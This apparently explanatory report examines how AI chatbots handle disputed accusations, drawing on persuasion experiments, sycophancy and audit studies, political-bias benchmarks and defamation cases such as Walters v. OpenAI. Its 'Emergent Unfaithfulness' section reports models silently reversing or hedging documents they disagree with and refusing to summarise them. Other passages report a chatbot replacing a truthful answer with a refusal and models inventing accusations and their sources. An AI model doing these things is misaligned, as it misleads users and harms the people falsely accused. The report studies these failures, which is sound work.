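Access to evidence may also protect people from a bad verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. The explanations didn't make people rely too heavily on the model, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. A weighed answer should therefore both describe the test report and link to it.

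### What persuades people to give up a false accusation

Conspiracy theories accuse powerful people of secret plots. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI model argue against it with evidence that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, unusually large effects for a correction.

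In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of these conversations at a time to find out why they worked. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the original method lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. Halving the length of the AI's responses, or warning people that it would try to change their minds, made no detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though it still told them the theory was false.

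A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single tailored message and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. The single-message result is encouraging because many chatbot users read one answer and leave. However, the message addressed reasons participants had already written down, and a user who asks a short question about Veldar gives the model much less to work with.

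Most people didn't abandon their theory altogether. Of those in the first experiment who began on the "true" side of the scale and had the original conversation, 16.5% ended on the "false" side. The experiment could also have missed fairly large differences between versions, up to about 6 or 7 points. The researchers measured belief in the theory, so the results don't show whether people thought better of those it accused.

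The experiments also counted any fall in belief as a success. Like the method in Schmid's vaccine experiments, the method they tested could talk people out of believing a true accusation. Costello and colleagues note that some conspiracies are real.

### What it costs to seem unfair

Whether people think a chatbot is fair affects how much they learn from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists while remaining truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician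 from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

A model that people see as partisan will therefore correct fewer of their mistakes, which strengthens the case for calm wording. But in the conspiracy experiment, removing the evidence reduced the effect by about 65%, from 10.9 points to 3.8. The two percentages come from different topics and scales, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a model would correct fewer mistakes overall if it left out Veldar's test report to look impartial.

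Seeming helpful and being accurate can also go together. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised responses from an AI model moved closer to the truth than a control group did, and more of them said they felt better informed. Seeming helpful and being accurate conflict most when users take a plain statement of fact as a sign of bias, because a model may then be unable to satisfy them without leaving out what the evidence shows.

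## Tests of how models handle disputed claims

To find out how often models write two-sided answers, which can mislead people, researchers ask several models the same questions and grade the answers. Most of these tests use claims that the graders consider settled, because otherwise the graders would struggle to tell a fair answer from an evasive one.

### When the user sounds doubtful

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it shades its answers towards what a user seems to want. A sycophantic model might describe settled science as one view among several as soon as someone expresses doubt. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this in three small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Some questions were about an established fact of climate science, vaccine safety or evolution, and others presented a common myth as the user's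 own belief. Cheon kept the questions the same but varied the user's accompanying remarks, from none to strong scepticism, and collected 135,000 answers.

None of the models' answers showed much false balance. An automated judge scored it from 0 to 3, and the scores were near 0 at every level of user scepticism. Because this coarse scale could hide small changes, Cheon also measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the scientific consensus, hedge, or present two sides. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, with no detectable rise in hedging or two-sided wording. Qwen's rate of consensus phrases rose by 0.054 and its tone softened, while Mistral's rate barely changed.

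Strong scepticism raised Llama's rate of consensus phrases by 0.133 when it was correcting climate myths, but lowered it by 0.050 when it was correcting vaccine myths. Over five turns of growing scepticism about the climate, Llama's average firmness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but it became 0.38 points less firm when stating facts and 0.50 points firmer when correcting myths.

Mistral seems to have stayed steady partly because it barely detected the user's scepticism. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best of them were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Under five turns of pressure, Mistral did change and became more assertive.

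The five-turn results come from few questions, and counting phrases can't show whether a sentence is true. All three models are far smaller than those behind today's popular chatbots. For models of this size, at least, the study is evidence that a user's doubt alone does not produce false balance.

### When both sides have a case

A two-sided answer is often right when historians disagree. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, for example, while Russians credit Alexander Popov. Of the 75,896 answers they analysed, 60.5% presented the credit as fully contested, 34.9% named a main claimant but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 4.6% named one person as if nobody else had a claim.

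Two AI models coded the answers. They agreed 97.0% of the time on whether an answer acknowledged any dispute, but only 79.1% on which of the three groups it belonged to, so the 4.6% is more reliable than the 60.5%. There is also no correct figure to compare the 60.5% with. The tested models did at least distinguish between disputes, presenting the credit as fully contested in 99.0% of answers about calculus but only 8.7% of answers about the periodic table.

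The language of the question affected which claimants the answers mentioned. Popov appeared in 85% of answers to Russian questions about the radio and 48% of answers in other languages, while Marconi appeared in almost every answer. The study recorded whether a name appeared, but not whose name came first. After adjustment for answer length and other factors, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of a mention by about 80%. The models left out rivals most often when one claimant was famous and English-speaking and the others were less famous. Of the answers about insulin, 23.6% named a single discoverer as settled fact.

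Answers left out all rivals 3.1% of the time when the question named two claimants, compared with 11.2% when it named none.

If an accused person replied only in a local newspaper, a model that learned of the reply might still leave it out when someone asks about the accusation in another language. Asking what the accused has said would probably help, but only users who suspect a reply exists will think to ask.

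### What the audits count as failure

Researchers and news organisations have also audited the chatbots that people use every day. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports on an audit of chatbots' answers about Russia's war on Ukraine by the research group Policy Genome. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) audited chatbots' answers about conspiracy theories in *Just Asking Questions*. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts grade answers about 15 countries. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* presents the startup's test of chatbots on news and elections.

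| Audit | Questions | Who graded | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, put to six chatbots | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | Missing any of three things: a direct correction at the start, accurate analysis, the right conclusion |
| Samokhodskyi | Seven questions about the war, put to six chatbots | Policy Genome, using a baseline of documented facts | Endorsing propaganda, refusing, or treating clear facts as matters of perspective |
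| FitzGerald and colleagues | 5 to 15 questions on each of nine conspiracy theories, put to seven chatbots | The researchers | Giving a theory equal standing with verified information, playing down its seriousness, or encouraging people to explore it |
| Dragomir and colleagues | Short prompts on 30 topics, put to eight free chatbots | Experts on the region or subject | No pass mark; scores from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone |
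| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts, put to four chatbots | AI judges, adjusted until they agreed with experts 86% of the time | A factual error, a partisan lean, or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet |

These definitions differ enough that the same answer could pass one audit and fail another. For example, a correct answer that cited the Russian state outlet RT would pass NPR's test but fail Forum AI's.

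### Accusations between states

NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories, several of them accusations. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot rejected the premise. Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed more often than they succeeded.

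Some of the failures looked like careful answers. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and cautioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, but NPR's rule seems right for users who stop after the first paragraph. It also fits the earlier finding that people often miss a correction deep in a long answer.

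The sources available to a model partly explain such failures. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned outlets more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case for new accusations and for accusations against obscure people.

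Samokhodskyi's audit included well-documented accusations that the accused state denies, such as that Russia was responsible for the Bucha massacre and the downing of flight MH17. The four Western chatbots answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. On MH17, Grok reported Russia's denials but explained that investigators had debunked them, noting for instance that Ukraine had no working missile system of the relevant type in the area. However, the Western chatbots presented what Samokhodskyi considers clear facts as competing perspectives in 5–19% of cases.

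The percentages are consistent with 21 answers per chatbot, from seven questions in each of English, Ukrainian and Russian. If so, 5% is one answer and 19% is four.

The audit's main example is also debatable. Asked who provoked the conflict, one chatbot replied that it "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi responds that the European Court of Human Rights and UN investigations have documented Russia's aggression. That settles who attacked whom, but "provoked" also raises questions about motives and earlier events. The best answer would state the aggression as fact and mention differing perspectives only on those questions.

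The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian answers. The Russian chatbot Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. Samokhodskyi filmed Alice writing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal.

### Accusations against people and groups

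In late 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked chatbots about conspiracy theories, posing as a casually curious user. The chatbots usually countered claims that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks or that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They were less consistent about newer claims that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life or rigged the 2024 election. Grok's "Fun Mode" gave both sides more often than most of the other chatbots, but it did not give both sides for the claim that Israel was involved in 9/11.

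The researchers infer that companies add safeguards topic by topic, with special attention to racism and national trauma. If that is right, the safeguards would not cover accusations against an ordinary company or an unknown person.

Answers about the assassination of President Kennedy stood out for giving both sides. One ChatGPT answer mentioned possible CIA involvement in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, and acknowledged only later that there was no concrete evidence. The researchers chose this theory as one that others had comprehensively debunked, but they also attribute the pattern to the many "genuinely open questions" about the killing. Some of the answers they marked as problematic may therefore have been reasonable. The chatbots they tested are also two years old.

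In the 15-country study, chatbots avoided judging accusations in a different way, by describing them vaguely. The experts gave the chatbots high marks for neutrality, with country averages from 3.75 to 4.69, and lower marks for balance, from 3.38 for Peru to 4.12 for Brazil. Balance meant treating the relevant sides and actors fairly without leaving out important ones. Answers about corruption and past violence scored slightly lower overall than answers about social policy (3.98 against 4.13) and were weakest on balance.

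A gap of 0.15 on a five-point scale means little by itself, especially since a different panel might have scored the answers differently. The experts' comments are more informative. They found that chatbots tended to fall back on words like "tensions" and "debates" on subjects such as caste in India and alleged abuses by security forces in West Papua. Answers about Romanian healthcare described low spending and staff shortages but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate local coverage. A chatbot that wrote of "debates over product safety at Veldar" would sound neutral while leaving out the test report.

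### Elections, corruption and faulty premises

Forum AI's judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers, ranging from about 9% of ChatGPT's to 43% of Grok's. The startup also found that 90% of answers about elections failed in some way. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so about 54% must have failed only because of a political lean or a poor choice of sources.

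Forum AI cites a ChatGPT answer about political corruption as one example of a neutrality failure. ChatGPT first declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered an "evidence-based shortlist" and named Donald Trump as the clearest case. The answer contradicted itself. But whether it was unfair to Trump depends on the evidence cited and on whether ChatGPT applied the same standard to other politicians, and a check for partisan lean can't determine either.

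Forum AI builds the AI judges it used, so it benefits if people conclude that chatbots need outside evaluation. Anthropic responded to the results by asking to see the underlying data.

Chatbots did better on plain facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC News stories, and the best got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. But in a summary for Stanford HAI, the researchers say the chatbots became much less reliable when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

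This matters because people often put an accusation into a question's premise, as in "Why did Veldar hide the fault?" Chatbots seem to handle plainly false premises better. All the chatbots in NPR's test rejected the premise about the monastery, and FitzGerald and colleagues found that chatbots countered leading questions slightly more often than neutral ones (78% against 73%). Questions that are mostly right may be harder, such as one that correctly mentions Veldar's test report but wrongly assumes it names the managers who decided to wait.

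### When a model turns a finding into an allegation

A model can also add doubt that its source doesn't contain. Suppose a court rules that Veldar concealed the fault, and a user uploads the judgment and asks for a summary. A summary that reads "the court document alleges concealment" would misreport the judgment.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this kind of error with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair followed the same template and differed only in their central claim, which agreed with models' beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise the documents and compared how often they reported each claim as written.

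All 22 model versions were more faithful to documents they agreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points, in a version without explicit safety training, to 32.3 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarised only 66.7% of the documents that contradicted its beliefs. Bigger models tended to have larger gaps. In Llama 3.1, the gap grew from 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version to 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

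An AI grader sorted the unfaithful summaries by type, including hedging, in which "confirmed" became "claims" or "alleges". Other failures were more common on sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, where Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of the contradictory documents. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries and hedged in only 4.9%. The same model was faithful 90.9% of the time before a training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 36.3% of the time afterwards. The researchers suspect that this stage penalised models for passing on objectionable claims, even in a summary.

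Many of the contradictory claims were false, so a model that resisted them often had the facts right. Its mistake was to change a summary without telling the reader. The researchers accepted summaries that reported the claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. A model could do the same with a judgment it has reason to doubt.

On political, moral and other subjects where models had no firm belief, every model faithfully summarised at least 86.6% of the contradictory documents when asked directly. This is fairly reassuring for cases involving an unfamiliar company like Veldar. The risk of an unfaithful summary may be greater when a document contradicts something the model learned in training, such as a report that a court has convicted a politician whom years of news stories described as cleared.

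### How even-handedness scores work

Developers' own tests mostly measure whether a model treats opposing political sides alike, rather than how it handles disputed claims. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help on the same topic from opposing political positions, for example with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, jokes and questions about what research supports a position.

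The main measure is the even-handedness score, the percentage of pairs in which both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A second measure counts answers that acknowledge opposing arguments, and a third counts refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers by giving a probability for each judgment, and Anthropic used 0.5 as the cutoff.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%.

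The score compares two conversations with each other, so a model can score high by writing a one-sided essay for each party instead of giving both sides in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing arguments in only 35% of its answers, a figure Anthropic first reported as 28% and later corrected.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

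- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing political questions without a good reason

In OpenAI's test of political bias, where lower scores are better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias. The test left out answers that depend on web search, which is how a chatbot would look up most recent accusations. None of its five scores measures whether an answer is true.

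### A pair in which one side is wrong

In a hypothetical case, Governor Lind wins re-election and her opponents accuse her party of stuffing ballot boxes. A full hand recount and a court-ordered audit then find no extra ballots. In separate conversations, a tester asks a model what evidence shows that Lind's party stuffed the boxes and what evidence shows that the election was clean. The table gives the likely results under Anthropic's published criteria. These are predictions, since nobody has run this pair of questions.

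| Reply about ballot stuffing | Reply about a clean election | Even-handedness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs presenting rumours as strong evidence | Three paragraphs on the recount and the audit | Likely pass | First reply misleading |
| Two sentences saying that the recount and the audit found no extra ballots | Three paragraphs on the recount and the audit | Likely fail | Both accurate |
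| "This is complex and people disagree" | Three paragraphs on the recount and the audit | Depends on the grader | First reply evasive |
| Three paragraphs on each allegation and what the recount and the audit found | Three paragraphs on the same allegations and findings | Possible pass | Both accurate |

The third row reflects a disagreement between graders. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude graded those pairs as failing.

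The last row shows that a model may still score well after correcting a false accusation if it explains the correction as fully as it would defend the other side. But the criteria also include similar strength of evidence, and there is no strong evidence that Lind's party cheated, so a strict grader could fail the last pair and pass the first. Without an independent record of which claims are true, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge to recognise that the rumours are worthless.

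A few pairs with a false side could change how models rank. Gemini's 97% and Claude Sonnet's 94% differ by about 40 of the 1,350 pairs. If 40 pairs had a false side, a model that briefly corrected the falsehood each time could score three points lower than an otherwise identical model that argued for it at length.

### The developers' reasons and their critics

Anthropic measures symmetry because it believes a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or won't engage with some arguments, fails to respect users' independence. It treats accuracy as a separate goal, so the score was not meant to reward false claims. It wants Claude to stay factually accurate on any topic and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that very different measures might give different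 results. It wanted a test that detects meaningful bias without setting an impossibly high standard.

Automation made it practical to test thousands of prompts and made the grading more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% in a similar test with human graders. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, particularly if neither checks the facts.

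OpenAI argues that bias can show in framing, emphasis and style even when every fact is correct, so fact-checking alone would miss it. Its test also offers some protection against false balance, because the grader penalizes one-sided answers only when several legitimate viewpoints exist. The grader's designers used model answers to check its scores. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and in the case of an accusation, this is often what the two sides disagree about.

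Critics have directly discussed the problem of false claims, but mostly without measurements. The press release *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* mentions concerns that Anthropic's approach could encourage false equivalence between vaccine science and anti-vaccine claims. A 2025 news article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, describes OpenAI's aim as "preventing validation, not seeking truth" and says the company didn't specify who wrote its prompts.

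Outside tests also show more slant than readers might expect from Anthropic's even-handedness scores. In Forum AI's test, Claude's neutrality failures leaned left 13 times as often as right. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments. These findings are compatible with those scores, because a model can help both parties equally when asked and still lean one way on an open question.

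Forum AI proposes grading answers against the evidence. In *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, it argues that developers have published little proof that AI graders can handle hard questions, such as how to weigh competing sources in a fast-moving conflict. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, it describes judges that start from the evidence, the state of expert knowledge and the remaining uncertainty.

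That is much closer to what an accusation requires. But Forum AI's judges agree with experts only 86% of the time, and Forum AI calibrated them on subjects that have experts, such as economics and national security, while no expert panel exists for what a heater company's managers knew in 2021.

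## Court cases over accusations repeated or invented by AI

Courts have begun to decide when AI developers are liable for what their models write about people. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, someone who repeats a defamatory accusation, meaning one that harms its subject's reputation, can be as liable as the person who first made it. Naming the accuser is not a defence in itself. If a newspaper prints "a former engineer says Veldar hid a dangerous fault" and Veldar sues in England, a defence of truth requires the newspaper to prove that Veldar hid the fault, not just that the engineer said so.

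Lord Devlin explained the repetition rule in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph*, a 1963 House of Lords case. Putting "I have been told that" in front of a libel does not protect the person repeating it from liability. Otherwise anyone could safely spread a lie by attributing it to somebody else.

American law applies the same rule but also requires fault. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence.

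Adding the accused's reply doesn't necessarily remove liability, but a refutation can, because English courts read an article as a whole. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors sued a paper for printing their faces on pornographic photographs, but lost because the accompanying text made clear the pictures were fake. A bare denial like "Veldar denies it" seldom has that effect, because readers can still believe the charge, as the experiments on denials showed.

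### Exceptions for accurate or balanced reports

Most American states recognise a fair report privilege. It protects an accurate and fair summary of an official record or proceeding, such as a trial or a government report, even if an accusation in it turns out to be false. Some states don't extend it to a lawsuit's opening complaint until a judge has acted on the case. An AI answer could qualify fairly easily, because a court can compare it with the record. An accurate summary of the engineer's lawsuit and Veldar's test report would have a good claim to the privilege in many states. The claim would be much weaker if the summary said that a court had "found" what the engineer only alleged, or if it relied on a forum post.

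Britain also protects fair and accurate reports. For some kinds of report, a publisher loses that protection under the Defamation Act 1996 if it refuses a request from the person concerned to publish a reasonable explanation or contradiction. A newspaper can print the reply for roughly the same readers, but a chatbot's developer has no obvious way to reach the users who read the original answer.

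The neutral reportage doctrine more closely fits an answer that presents an accusation alongside its rebuttal. *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977) arose from a New York Times article that reported a charge by the society, a bird conservation group, that some scientists who defended the pesticide DDT were being paid to lie. The article also included the scientists' denials. A jury found against the newspaper, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict. It held that the First Amendment protects accurate and disinterested reporting of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure, whatever the reporter privately thinks of the charges. A reporter who endorses the charges loses that protection.

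Few publishers can rely on the neutral reportage doctrine. The US Supreme Court has never adopted it, and several courts have rejected it. In *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply it to a newspaper that had reported a councillor's accusations against two other local officials, even though the article included a reply. Even where courts accept the doctrine, it probably wouldn't protect the Veldar answer, because the accuser is one former employee and the company may not be a public figure.

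The reportage provision in section 4(3) of the UK Defamation Act 2013 does not require the accuser to be prominent. It covers an "accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the claimant was a party", and the dispute between Veldar and its engineer fits that description. But the provision only requires the court to disregard the publisher's failure to check whether the accusation was true. The publisher must still show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A newspaper can call the editor who decided to publish as a witness. Nobody at an AI company decides to publish a particular answer, and it is unclear whether a general policy about contested claims would satisfy the belief requirement.

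Neutral reportage and section 4(3) therefore give developers some legal reason to prefer a side-by-side answer, since a model that concludes that the evidence against Veldar is strong may no longer count as neutral. But a developer can also defend an answer that weighs the evidence by trying to prove that it is true, and both American and English law give considerable protection to opinions based on accurately stated facts. The developer is in a better position if the model describes the test report before drawing a conclusion from it than if the model gives only the conclusion.

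### Accusations that nobody had made

These exceptions assume that somebody made the accusation. In most of the AI lawsuits so far, nobody had.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The suit made no such accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI.

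Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes the Overview as stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales. The attorney general had not sued the company. According to Wolf River, Google cited several sources for the claim, none of which contained it.

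Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over 22 answers that its AI tools gave between August and October 2025. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists them in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Nine contained claims that other people had accused him of something, for example that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct. Starbuck says Google's tools invented the claims and their sources, and Google has not argued that the answers were true.

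In these cases the models hedged as a careful writer would, by attributing the charge to someone else, but the attribution itself was false. If Google's model had added "Starbuck denies the allegations", that sentence might well have been accurate, but it would have made things worse by implying that real women had accused him. A reader could reasonably take the answer for a balanced account of a public controversy. So before a model looks for the accused's reply, it needs to find the accusation in a source it can open. If it can't find one, it should say so or leave the accusation out.

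A case before a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), involved both invented and repeated accusations. Two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews had linked them to subscription traps and other scams. The Overviews had apparently confused them with unrelated companies, and the article they cited first didn't mention the publishers. But Google pointed to real online reviews in which customers complained of unfriendly service and of subscriptions they had paid for but not received.

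In other disputes, AI attributed real crimes to the wrong person. Microsoft's Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having been jailed for bribery in a case where he was the whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but never did.

As of 15 November 2026, *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (報新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese survey of these disputes, had found no report of an appeal by Walters and no state-court ruling on the substance of Wolf River's claim. In June 2026, Google was preparing to appeal in Germany, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

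| Case | Decision so far | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, 19 May 2025 | No reported appeal |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Federal judge returned the case to state court, 9 January 2026 | No reported ruling on defamation |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Judge refused to dismiss the case, 24 July 2026 | Case continues |
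| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Preliminary injunction against Google, 28 May 2026 | Google planned to appeal |

The Minnesota decision was purely procedural. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court after learning how much money was at stake, but took almost three months.

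### What a warning is worth

AI companies usually warn users that their models make mistakes, and courts have disagreed about how far this protects the companies. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The judge decided that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken ChatGPT's statement that way. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he sent and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He also knew from experience that it made things up, had a copy of the real complaint, and worked out within about 90 minutes that the claim was false.

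That reasoning depends heavily on Riehl. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) notes that the decision leaves open what happens when users don't know a statement is invented. Wolf River's customers saw the claim above ordinary search results, with links that seemed to support it.

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings counted against it because they showed the company knew it was circulating unreliable statements (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). The judge rejected this, holding that knowing a product can make mistakes is not negligence, since otherwise a developer would be liable for every error however much care it took. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* also explains that Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done and admitted he had suffered no actual damages. OpenAI could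 therefore have won even without the warnings.

In Delaware, Google relied on the Georgia decision, but Adams declined to follow it at such an early stage. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any warnings, and Adams had no evidence of what they contained or whether the people who read about him had seen them. At this stage she had to accept his allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. She left the effect of any warnings undecided until both sides had exchanged evidence.

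The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It said people are responsible for a false statement even if others could disprove it by further research. It compared the Overview to a front-page headline that makes a complete claim by itself, since many people read only the headline. The court also noted that the Overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

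This part of the court's reasoning also applies to answers that present an accusation alongside a rebuttal. One of the two Overviews mentioned only "indications" of scams, and the court banned that wording too. A developer who relies on "allegedly" in the first sentence and a warning at the bottom of the screen would probably do badly before the same judges.

### Why Munich and Georgia reached different results

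The publishers in Munich wanted Google to stop making the statements. A German court can order someone to stop making an unlawful statement without finding them at fault, so Google's efforts to prevent errors were not a defense. The court did not decide whether Google owed the publishers compensation. Walters, who sued for money, had to prove fault and, as a public figure, also had to meet the actual malice standard.

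The two legal systems also place the burden of proof differently. In Germany, someone who makes a factual claim that seriously harms a reputation has to show that it is true. Google offered the customer reviews as evidence, but the court held that a few reviews by unknown users could not establish what had happened. It added that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the complaints at all. The court refused to ban another claim, that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. Because that claim was less damaging, the publishers had to disprove it, and they had not.

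The burden of proof hardly mattered in the Georgia case, because everybody knew that ChatGPT's claim was false, but it would matter a great deal for an accusation someone has actually made that nobody can yet prove or disprove. American plaintiffs generally have to prove that a statement is false when the subject is of public concern, so repeating an unproven accusation is much safer in the United States than in Germany.

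Both legal systems give search engines some protection for other people's content, but the Munich court refused to extend it to the Overviews. It treated them as Google's own statements because they answered the question with "Yes", organised the material under their own headings and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over those claims, since no other website had made them. Google told The Decoder, for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, which is hard to reconcile with the court's findings.

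In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that others provide. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel say it is unsettled whether this protection applies to AI answers, while *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, treats AI-generated content as unprotected. If courts adopt that view, a search engine could be immune when it displays another site's accusation but liable when it summarises the same accusation in its own words.

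The Munich judges classed the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. They still banned it, mainly because it rested on the false link to other companies. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. Under that approach, a court could ban a model's assessment that the evidence is strong if the facts behind it were false.

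### Harm, incentives and the missing cases

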